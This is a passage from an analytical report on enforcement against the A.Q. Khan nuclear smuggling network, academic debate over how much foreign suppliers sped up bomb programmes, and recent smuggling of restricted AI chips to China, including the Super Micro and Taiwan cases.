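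The charges against the Tinners cover conduct only up to 18 June 2003, the day the family signed a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In August 2007 the Swiss cabinet refused to let prosecutors pursue the Tinners for working for a foreign state. As a result, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011), prosecutors could not properly establish whether the family had helped foreign services expose Libya's programme.

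That November the cabinet went further and ordered the destruction of everything the police had seized from the family. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that the material included plans for nuclear weapons, one of them an advanced design that may have come from Pakistan. The cabinet had good reason to worry about holding such plans, but it was also under pressure. The justice minister had told colleagues that the United States wanted Switzerland to hand over the data or destroy it completely.

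But the destruction order covered about 900,000 files, most of which can't have been weapon plans, and the justice ministry expected it to end the prosecution. *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliament's oversight body, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, found the blanket destruction disproportionate. The ministry had known about the plans for 16 months, and nobody had identified a specific threat to them. The United States had also suggested that a nuclear-weapon state keep the plans and let Swiss investigators go on using them, but the cabinet never discussed the offer.

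The case survived partly by luck. In December 2008 a prosecutor found a copy of the federal police's final report in an archive, along with 39 folders of attachments. Other governments and the IAEA also had copies of some of the evidence.

Even so, the judges accepted the plea bargain reluctantly. They thought the sentences were as low as they could be, and did not understand why Friedrich, whom they saw as the ringleader, got the lightest. They gave the work for the CIA little weight, because they believed the family had done it mainly for money and in the hope of escaping punishment. But with so much evidence gone, a full trial might have collapsed. The sons' terms, which DW (2012) reported as 50 and 41 months, matched the time they had already spent in detention. (Albright and Rietz give Marco only 2.4 years, but the court's detention dates support the longer figure.)

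The law was also hard to apply. Much of the work took place in Dubai, Turkey and Malaysia, and Swiss law punished acts abroad only if they violated an international agreement that bound Switzerland. The judges admitted that it was not entirely clear what this condition required, and the NPT places duties on states rather than individuals. An engineer accused of assisting the family did contest his case, and the same court acquitted him and awarded him 35,000 francs, according to Swissinfo's *Tinner assistant acquitted in nuclear smuggling case*.

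Albright and Rietz, whose institute had assisted the prosecution, think the convictions are a strong deterrent. That seems optimistic, because the judges presented evidence that the family had received 25.6 million francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir, and suspected that some of the money was still hidden. But four years in detention with no release date is a serious penalty, and longer than most of the network served.

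### Missing evidence in Germany and South Africa

Germany first tried Lerch in Mannheim in 2006. That trial failed because the court found that the government had withheld documents, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. At a second trial, in Stuttgart, he admitted helping to design and make pipework for the Libyan plant. The U.S. Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008) records that he had to pay €3.5 million, roughly what the network had paid him. The judge credited him with 22 months of detention, took off another year because the proceedings had taken so long, and made the rest of his sentence probation.

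Germany's War Weapons Control Act allows up to 15 years in prison for serious cases. But according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*, the government could not show that Lerch had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons programme, and potential witnesses such as Tahir and Wisser were abroad. Prosecutor Sigrid Hegmann told the consulate that her side settled because foreign governments had not cooperated. Germany sent fifteen requests for help, but only those to Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia got a proper answer. The United States and Britain answered partly or not at all. South Africa's refusal hurt the case most, because much of the evidence was probably there.

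South Africa's prosecutors got more help from foreign governments. In the National Prosecuting Authority's *S v Gerhard Wisser* (2007), they thanked both the United States and Britain for evidence or other assistance. Wisser ran Krisch Engineering, where Geiges was design director. Wisser pleaded guilty to seven counts, which included making systems for the Libyan centrifuge plant, trying to export them, and forging order forms in 1995 to get vacuum equipment for Pakistan. The court imposed prison terms of ten, five and three years but suspended all of them. Some reports gave the total as an 18-year prison sentence without mentioning the suspension. Wisser also gave up €2.8 million and 6 million rand, which may have been the heavier penalty.

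Expatica (2008) reported that Geiges was 69 and gravely ill with cancer when he made his own plea deal in February 2008. Prosecutors had wanted to try him in secret so that no one could learn from the evidence how to build a bomb, but the Mail & Guardian and a free-speech group had successfully opposed this. His plea ended a case that might have lasted three years, and it meant the government did not have to disclose its nuclear secrets in public.

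### Punishment without trial

Malaysia arrested Tahir in May 2004 under its Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention without trial. A deputy minister said Tahir would not go to court because his offences were "at an international level", according to Dawn. But Malaysia apparently had no suitable crime to charge him with, since its nuclear licensing law did not cover the parts. It released him in June 2008 but kept him under police watch. The home minister did not say whether the investigation had found him innocent (Taipei Times (2008)). Tahir spent about as long in custody as Urs Tinner did, without being convicted. Much of the public account of the network relies on Tahir's police statement, but nobody cross-examined him about it in open court in Malaysia.

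In January 2009 the United States imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies. The U.S. Department of State's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) lists the measures. They barred all 16 from American government contracts, banned imports from them for two years, and denied export credit to all but one. They also froze any American assets of ten people, including Khan, Tahir, Lerch and Wisser. The sanctions rested on administrative findings rather than convictions, and the list includes Peter Griffin and his son Paul, whom no court had convicted, and two Malaysians, although Malaysian police had cleared the factory of wrongdoing.

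The sanctions notice does not name the Tinners. It gives no reason for leaving them out, but their work for the CIA is the obvious explanation. The sanctions came five years after the network had collapsed, so they can have done little to disrupt it, though they may have made it harder for its members to start again. The United States lifted its sanctions on Tahir in December 2019.

### A law for every state

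The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It dealt directly with the problem that Malaysia and Dubai had exposed, which was that a country could belong to the NPT and still have no law against what the network did there. The resolution requires every UN member to:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them;
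- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or traffic in such weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does;
- keep account of related materials and guard them, police its borders, and control exports, re-exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, with penalties for breaches.

The Council normally gives orders about a particular conflict or country, but here it told all 191 UN members what laws to pass, with no end date. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding. It had done something similar only once before, in a resolution on terrorism after the September 2001 attacks.

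Several governments objected that the Security Council's fifteen members, five of them with vetoes and nuclear weapons, should not legislate for everyone else. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, made this argument but voted for the resolution. Others complained that the text put new duties on countries without nuclear weapons but none on those that had them. These were fair points about who makes the rules. The best answer was that a treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and the states most useful to smugglers could have declined to sign it.

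The resolution has its own gap because it defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without the lawful authority of any state. If Khan had his government's approval for a sale, the bans on non-state actors would not clearly cover him, leaving only the general duty to control exports. RUSI notes that North Korea built a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. No law against private traffickers would have prevented its construction.

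More than 180 states have sent the Council's 1540 committee at least one report on their laws, but the committee relies heavily on what governments tell it and cannot punish them. The resolution also requires controls to be "appropriate" and "effective" without defining either word. Many states have banned the weapons themselves, which is easy, but have weaker rules on brokering, transit and finance, which require trained officials and slow down trade.

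### Closing the Libyan route

The two countries that mattered most to the Libyan order took three and six years to act on the resolution. The United Arab Emirates passed its export-control law in August 2007. The law covered re-exports and transit as well as exports, so it applied to Dubai trading companies even when their goods were only passing through. In 2010 Emirati officials said they had closed about 40 companies for breaching sanctions on Iran. The country replaced the law with a broader one in 2021.

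Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before a nuclear security summit in Washington. The Act requires permits for listed goods and covers brokers, transit and unlisted items meant for weapons. Under the Act, the factory in Shah Alam would have needed a permit to export purpose-made centrifuge parts, and prosecutors could have charged Tahir as a broker. The Act does not solve the problem that Malaysia's specialists could not recognise the parts from photographs.

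Neither country joined the NSG, but both adopted much of what its members do, without a say in the rules. This suggests that pressure from Washington and the Security Council achieved more here than an invitation to join would have.

### The suppliers tighten their own rules

At the May 2004 meeting that admitted China, NSG members agreed that each of them should have a catch-all control, which would apply to unlisted goods if the government warned the exporter of a nuclear-weapons use or the exporter already knew of one. Several members already had such a control. A catch-all control would have given Britain the legal power to stop Emerson's inverters from going to Pakistan in the 1970s, but it would do much less against sellers like the Malaysian factory's managers, who said they suspected nothing.

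In 2005 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made effective export controls in the buyer's country a condition of nuclear supply, a belated response to buyers that resell. Agreeing on rules for enrichment technology took longer. President Bush proposed in February 2004 that suppliers refuse it to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Other members, some of which wanted to remain free to acquire the technology themselves, would not agree to a flat ban.

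The June 2011 compromise replaced the promise of "restraint" with conditions. The buyer must belong to the NPT, comply with its safeguards agreement and accept the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol. Brazil rejected the protocol, so members accept a regional inspection arrangement instead for now, such as the one between Brazil and Argentina. Suppliers should also try to provide enrichment plants that the buyer cannot copy. These terms are sensible for open sales, but they would not have stopped Khan, who took his designs from a Dutch laboratory.

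### Does enforcement work now?

No network like Khan's has come to light since 2004. But Iran and North Korea have relied heavily on their own illicit purchases abroad, as Pakistan did in the 1970s, according to RUSI's commentary. Such purchases are harder to stop because there is no single supplier to expose.

In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) judged that the problem was getting worse. They found that smugglers usually route orders through countries with weak controls but can trick suppliers anywhere, including in the United States. They also expected more trouble from countries that were learning to make sensitive goods but had not yet learned to control them, and they worried most about China.

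One American case supports them. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in Boston in 2015 to helping Iran obtain more than 1,000 pressure transducers, instruments that measure the gas pressure inside a centrifuge plant. The transducers were on the control lists, and they left the United States under export licences that named false customers in China. Staff at the manufacturer's Shanghai subsidiary helped with the deception. British police arrested Cheng, Britain extradited him, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, far more than any of Khan's associates served. But the United States dropped the charges against his Iranian co-defendant in January 2016 in a prisoner exchange.

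Iran kept buying foreign components. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned an Iranian company, Atbin Ista, which it accused of obtaining them for the firm that makes Iran's centrifuges. A rise in the number of such cases could mean better policing or more smuggling, and nobody can count the orders that got through.

Even the public evidence on North Korea has become thinner. A UN panel of experts had reported on the country's purchases since 2009, but Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. That September, North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between long rows of centrifuges. In October, eleven governments set up a replacement for the panel outside the UN.

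## How much did outside suppliers speed up the bomb programmes?

Outside suppliers probably saved Khan's customers less time than the size of the sales suggests. Libya never got a working plant, and Iran may have gained a few years. North Korea gained the most, but it made its first bomb from plutonium, without Khan's centrifuges. These judgements rest on guesses about how each country would have managed alone, and scholars disagree about that.

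### Could most countries build a centrifuge alone?

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Kemp, who teaches nuclear engineering at MIT, studied the history of centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries, the technical demands of the machine, and once-secret studies by the American and British governments. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had also talked to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology was a barrier at first but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s.

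Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports one researcher's count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level he thinks many or most developing countries could now match. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, cites the same study as finding that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. The counts probably differ because a country can run a small programme and still get some help.

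*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp on how far the requirements for enriching uranium had fallen. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Libya's deal with Khan was for a plant about ten times as productive, at perhaps $100 million. That looked cheaper per bomb, which may be part of why Libya wanted it.

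The basic design was not secret either. The University of Virginia produced a report on it in 1960, and Iraq's programme director later said he had obtained a copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. Australia started its own programme with two engineers and had at most six researchers on it in the first three years.

Kemp would keep supplier controls, which he thinks still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb, and add to the difficulties of badly run programmes. But he wants governments to do more to address the reasons countries seek nuclear weapons, such as threats from their neighbours or a desire for status. Most of the countries that learned to build centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to build a bomb.

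Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, agrees, and thinks the NPT already does much of this political work. He says only nine states are known or suspected to have carried on secret nuclear work after joining the treaty, and that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. He seems to overlook North Korea, which joined in 1985 and later built a bomb.

Kemp's evidence on engineering is good, but it covers less than his title suggests, because a country with a centrifuge plant can produce bomb material but still has to design and build a weapon. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan (2010) complains that technical writing about countries' ability to build a bomb has often ignored political factors. Kemp partly accepts this, since he says the hard part is knowing how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq lacked this knowledge.

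At least one of the old American studies is also less favourable to him. In it, Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a government contractor, concluded that even an unindustrialised country such as Cuba could develop centrifuges within eight years, but only if a larger nation helped.

### What do the statistics on nuclear assistance show?

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that outside help is one of the main reasons countries acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig, a political scientist, compared 156 countries year by year from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as having received "sensitive" assistance if another state had helped it design or build a bomb, given it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Help with ordinary reactors did not count. Twelve countries met this definition.

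He then estimated the hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons, which is the chance that a country without them gets them in a given year. His model allowed for income, industry, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and trade. In this model, sensitive assistance multiplied the hazard by about eight, an increase of 711 per cent (the coefficient was 2.09 on a logarithmic scale). Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent. When he matched countries that had received help with similar ones that had not, the increase was about 1,200 per cent.

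The standard errors of these estimates imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 28 times the hazard for the full sample, and 1.1 to 17 times for countries with programmes. The study is therefore some evidence that assistance matters, but it gives very little idea of how much.

Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig reports in an endnote that the effect of assistance is no longer statistically significant if he removes any two of the three, which he says is not surprising because only one case remains. With so few cases, the statistics add only a little to what a historian could learn by studying the three countries.

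Other scholars have criticised this kind of research more generally. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous and that researchers rarely test enough alternatives. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* adds that with so few cases, a small change in how a researcher codes events can change the findings. Kroenig did try other dates, and his results held. But he codes Egypt oddly, listing it as having received French reprocessing help in 1980 yet using it as an example of a country that failed to get a bomb because suppliers kept turning it down. He may have thought the French help was too small to matter, but his yes-or-no variable cannot show that.

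Motive is a harder problem, because governments that badly want a bomb are more likely both to look for help and to succeed without it. Kroenig's controls for rivalries and alliances only partly address this. The estimated effect falls by about half when he compares only countries that already had weapons programmes, which suggests that some of the original effect came from differences in motive.

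The study also covers little of the kind of leakage that supplied Pakistan. Kroenig counts only help from states, so he leaves out Khan's theft of Dutch designs and Pakistan's purchases from European firms. He does count Khan's own sales because he holds that Pakistan sponsored them, which is still disputed. But by his dating, Libya and North Korea first received help in 1997, and his data end in 2000.

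Kroenig and Kemp could both be right, since assistance may help the countries that get it while others manage without it. Kroenig's most successful cases involved far more help than Khan usually gave. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests, and Israel had a weapon by 1967. The Soviet Union gave China parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants and trained its technicians, and China tested a bomb in 1964, six years after the help began. Kroenig also found that industry mattered more than assistance, which is closer to Kemp's view. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about thirty times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as those that did not.

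### Why weren't the drawings enough?

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, thinks Khan's customers made poor use of what they bought partly because they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from drawings or manuals. He even argues that Khan's sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan copied, and his plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They omitted the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and tolerances, so an engineer who had to make a substitution could not tell whether the change mattered. The design was also complicated. Its rotor had several tubes joined by flexible bellows and had to pass through speeds at which it would vibrate dangerously. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine with a single tube that stayed below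 those speeds, but gave it up for Khan's. According to Montgomery, Kemp estimates that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, while countries that developed a simple machine themselves needed two years on average.

This comparison may not be fair. Laufer dates Pakistan's first enrichment to April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan returned home, so the result depends on whether the endpoint is the first enriched uranium or the finished design. Some of the other countries in Kemp's study were also much richer than Pakistan. The stolen plans may have slowed Pakistan down, but it is hard to be confident of that.

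Kroenig replies that experienced suppliers can pass on tacit knowledge by sending people. He says Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant that China had helped with was fully working. Khan said much of the help went the other way, from Pakistan to China. In either account, engineers from one country could show those from the other what to do in person, which was not possible with drawings sent through Dubai.

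A buyer also needs what Montgomery calls absorption capacity: money, factories, engineers, and managers who let people experiment. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an interest in playing down the harm he had done, but the IAEA's findings in Libya support his claim.

Montgomery cites work by several political scientists, including Jacques Hymans, which found that personal dictatorships seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly. (Military regimes seem to be an exception.) Hymans also warns that American vigilance about proliferation easily turns into exaggeration, as it did before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Anyone who judges a programme by its purchases is likely to make this mistake, because a badly run programme can buy a lot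 of equipment and never use it.

A badly managed programme can still succeed, though. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes competed with each other and nobody supervised Khan, but Pakistan got its bomb because it wanted one badly enough to keep funding the work despite the mistakes.

### How much time did each buyer save?

The savings in this table are rough estimates, and only the one for Libya is reasonably firm.

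| Buyer | What it built | Time saved on enrichment | Effect on a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | No working plant | None | None |
| Iran | About 19,000 centrifuges by 2014 | Zero to six years | No known bomb |
| North Korea | A plant with about 2,000 centrifuges by 2010 | Two to eight years | None on the first test, in 2006; probably a larger stockpile since |

The estimate for Libya is based on inspectors' finding that the P-2 parts were still in their boxes more than eight years after Libya revived its enrichment programme. By Kemp's average, a competent team could have designed a simple centrifuge of its own in about a quarter of that time. Libya did not have such a team, so it would probably have achieved nothing without Khan either. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, in which case its purchases were of some use.

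Iran is the most disputed case. Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Iran could have managed centrifuge enrichment without the network, and Braun and Chyba argued that trade centred on Pakistan had made the Iranian, Libyan and North Korean uranium programmes more dangerous. If Kemp is right that a basic centrifuge is easy to build, Iran could have built one without the network.

Khan gave Iran drawings of a centrifuge that already worked. Pakistan had needed about six years to get to that point, so six years is a reasonable upper limit on the time Iran saved. But by its own account Iran put little effort into the project for the first six years, and many of the parts it bought later were poor. Montgomery notes that Iran knew the original centrifuge was a bad design but could not test one based on a newer design until 2009. Iran therefore probably saved less, perhaps two years.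 This assumes that Iran would have started its own design in the 1980s if nobody had offered it one. If it would not have dared to, Khan's network mattered much more, as Albright and Hinderstein argue.

Khan's network supplied Iran with parts for about 500 centrifuges, but Jenkins put the number Iran had in 2014 at 19,000, so Iran must eventually have learned to make them itself. Even so, it moved more slowly than many people feared. Kroenig (2009) cited a 2007 American intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to produce nuclear weapons as early as 2009.

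North Korea made the best use of Khan's help. It chose the better P-2 centrifuge and, according to Montgomery, was probably making the parts at home by 2009. Unlike Libya, it also reportedly received coaching in Pakistan. Estimates of the time it saved range from two to eight years. The lower figure is Kemp's average for developing a simple centrifuge, a step North Korea was able to skip. The upper figure is roughly how long Pakistan worked with the P-1 before moving on to the P-2. But nobody outside North Korea knows when it began serious work on enrichment, or how much it had done before Khan's machines arrived.

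None of this brought forward North Korea's first test, but the plant did give the country a second source of bomb material, which Montgomery thinks has added to its stockpile. For a country that already has a few bombs, a second source may matter more than the date of the first bomb.

### Did controls prevent, delay or expose these programmes?

Supplier controls can prevent a weapons programme, delay it or make it visible to intelligence services. People who argue about whether controls "work" often have different effects in mind. The evidence is strongest for visibility, fairly good for delay and weak for prevention.

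Export controls alone seem to have stopped few, if any, determined governments. From the 1960s onwards, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help. Both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb. Kroenig takes this as evidence that refusals matter, but their effect is difficult to separate from Egypt's other reasons for stopping. Iraq spent billions of dollars and tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991, until a war ended the programme. Shortages of parts left Libya's plant unfinished, but the programme ended because Gaddafi decided to give it up.

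The claim that controls delay programmes is easier to support, and Kemp, the best-known sceptic, accepts that they can. They do so, Jenkins explains, by making countries develop the technology themselves and solve each problem as it comes up. It is harder to tell how much of a delay the controls caused. Bad parts and a tiny staff caused some of Iran's delay, and a difficult design caused some of Pakistan's. Controls contributed indirectly, because they were a large part of why these countries were buying from Khan.

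The value of a delay also depends on what governments do in the meantime. Libya progressed so slowly that it still had no plant when its government wanted to settle with the United States. Iran's slow progress gave other governments more time to negotiate. In North Korea's case, the time ran out without a lasting settlement.

The clearest evidence is that buying from outside suppliers made bomb programmes more visible, because investigators could trace buyers' orders. Khan's customers all used versions of the same machines, so once intelligence services knew what one buyer needed, they knew what to look for elsewhere. Montgomery says American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions revealed their purpose, and samples it later handed to the United States carried traces of highly enriched uranium. Montgomery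 also thinks that knowledge of the purchased designs helped those who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, including with the Stuxnet computer virus.

However, detecting a smuggling network did not always stop its sales. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that Khan's ring sold a set of highly sensitive nuclear plans while American and British intelligence were watching it, at least 18 months after they had identified the ring and begun to suspect that Libya was a customer.

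Warnings can also be wrong. Iraq ordered aluminium tubes too. They were for rockets, but the United States took them as evidence of a centrifuge programme before the 2003 invasion.

Montgomery counts the whole centrifuge trade as a success for nonproliferation because it steered buyers towards a bad design and exposed them. This seems right for Libya, arguable for Iran and wrong for North Korea, which got a good design and used it. Montgomery also assumes that countries will keep looking for shortcuts abroad. A government that took Kemp's advice and built a small plant from a simple design and ordinary materials would place few orders that anyone could trace.

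## How do restricted AI chips reach excluded buyers?

Since October 2022 the United States has applied supplier controls to the chips that train and run advanced AI models. China is the main excluded buyer. Its companies have obtained restricted chips, mostly Nvidia's, through firms in third countries that bought servers and secretly sent them to China. They have also rented chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Other chips came from Chinese makers such as Huawei, which need no American licence to sell inside China.

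### The rules in force

Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send a restricted chip, or a server containing one, to China. The rules restrict chips mainly based on their computing power, so Nvidia designed weaker models for the Chinese market, such as the H20. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licences for the H20 too. It eased that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

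In 2026 the United States loosened one control on chip exports and confirmed another. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets BIS consider sales of some stronger chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. Among other conditions, a product's shipments to China can't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and the buyer has to screen anyone who might use the chips remotely. In May BIS confirmed that exporters also need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries. That requirement dated from 2023, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the government had left it in doubt when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan it never enforced.

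On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the biggest change, adding the last two rows of this table.

| Where the chips are going | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A buyer in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review for some chips |
| A Chinese-owned company in another country | Licence needed |
| A data centre anywhere that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed, except for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops |
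| Any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for American-owned companies if the seller reports the sale |

China here includes Hong Kong, and the same rules apply to Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS chose the five countries in the last row because it saw a higher than normal risk that chips sent there would end up somewhere else.

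### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The largest smuggling case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors filed an indictment in New York on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment charges three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

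The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

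Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers everything the company bought, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth reached China, all within a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers went to China, since Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many.

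The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, nonworking copies of the real ones, to get past an audit by Super Micro's compliance team in August 2025. They used some of the dummies again when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number labels with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies.

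The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious. Commerce had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, so officials must have doubted the buyer for some time. The camera footage then gave prosecutors unusually direct evidence that someone had staged the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial was due in November, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors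 announced the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew about it.

### Other American cases

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries. An FBI official said the investigation had revealed sales to the Chinese government, which would make the case more serious than one about a commercial reseller. A grand jury has indicted Lui on three counts, which remain allegations.

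Some schemes began with a false buyer inside the United States. Prosecutors charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* alleges that his partners used straw purchasers who claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. A related case against the company Hao Global, involving 1,776 H100 chips, ended in a guilty plea. That number is small compared with the allegations about Super Micro, but it does not depend on a future trial.

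Smaller purchases also get through. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost about $1.7 million, and sellers bundled them into much larger contracts.

### Taiwan's approved buyer

In Taiwan, the companies' own employees allegedly helped the smugglers. Nvidia and Super Micro had private controls on servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). A buyer had to be on Nvidia's approved list, document the end user and promise not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies had to inspect the site.

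Prosecutors in Keelung allege that two men surnamed Chen got their company, Flying Tiger Technology, onto the list by undisclosed means. They then ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a data centre run by Chief Telecom. The defendants knew the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for so many. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, surnamed Chang, allegedly asked Nvidia to approve the order anyway and claimed someone had done the required checks.

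The chief executive of Albatron, one of Super Micro's distributors, allegedly found a Chinese buyer when the original one could not pay. The head of a trading company suggested another buyer. The first 66 servers went to China in three batches, 50 of them through Indonesia. Eight more went through Japan and Hong Kong, and Taiwanese authorities seized the last 56. Prosecutors say one of the Chens made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers that got through, or nearly $290,000 per server.

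The investigation became public in May 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* (2026) reports that investigators seized 50 servers, several luxury cars and NT$9 million in cash in what appears to be the same case. Prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August, according to The Korea Times (2026). Focus Taiwan reports eight, probably because it treats a ninth man, accused of issuing false invoices, as part of a related case. Prosecutors sought sentences of up to five years for seven of the defendants. The Chen who allegedly received the money was still wanted in August.

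None of the nine defendants is charged with breaking chip controls, because breaching the American rules is not a crime in Taiwan. The main charges are forgery and breach of trust, with Nvidia and Super Micro as the alleged victims. Prosecutors could bring these charges because the defendants had allegedly lied to the two companies. If a Taiwanese server maker had knowingly sold its own servers to China, prosecutors might have found these charges much harder to bring.

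In the Super Micro and Taiwan cases, the sellers needed a nominal buyer in a country where the sale looked legitimate, much as the Khan network did in Dubai. They also needed someone to vouch for that buyer, and the people best placed to do so worked for the manufacturer and earned money from sales.

### Could a chip show where it is?

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would address this weakness by reducing reliance on paperwork and warehouse visits. As introduced, it would require exporters to equip restricted chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

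One proposed way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply together travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China.

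Such a check would probably have exposed the dummy servers, because they did not work and could not have responded. It would do nothing about chips already in China, and smugglers with physical control of a server would have time to look for ways around it. But even a check that some smugglers could beat would be better than relying on serial numbers, which can be removed with a hair dryer.

### Renting instead of buying

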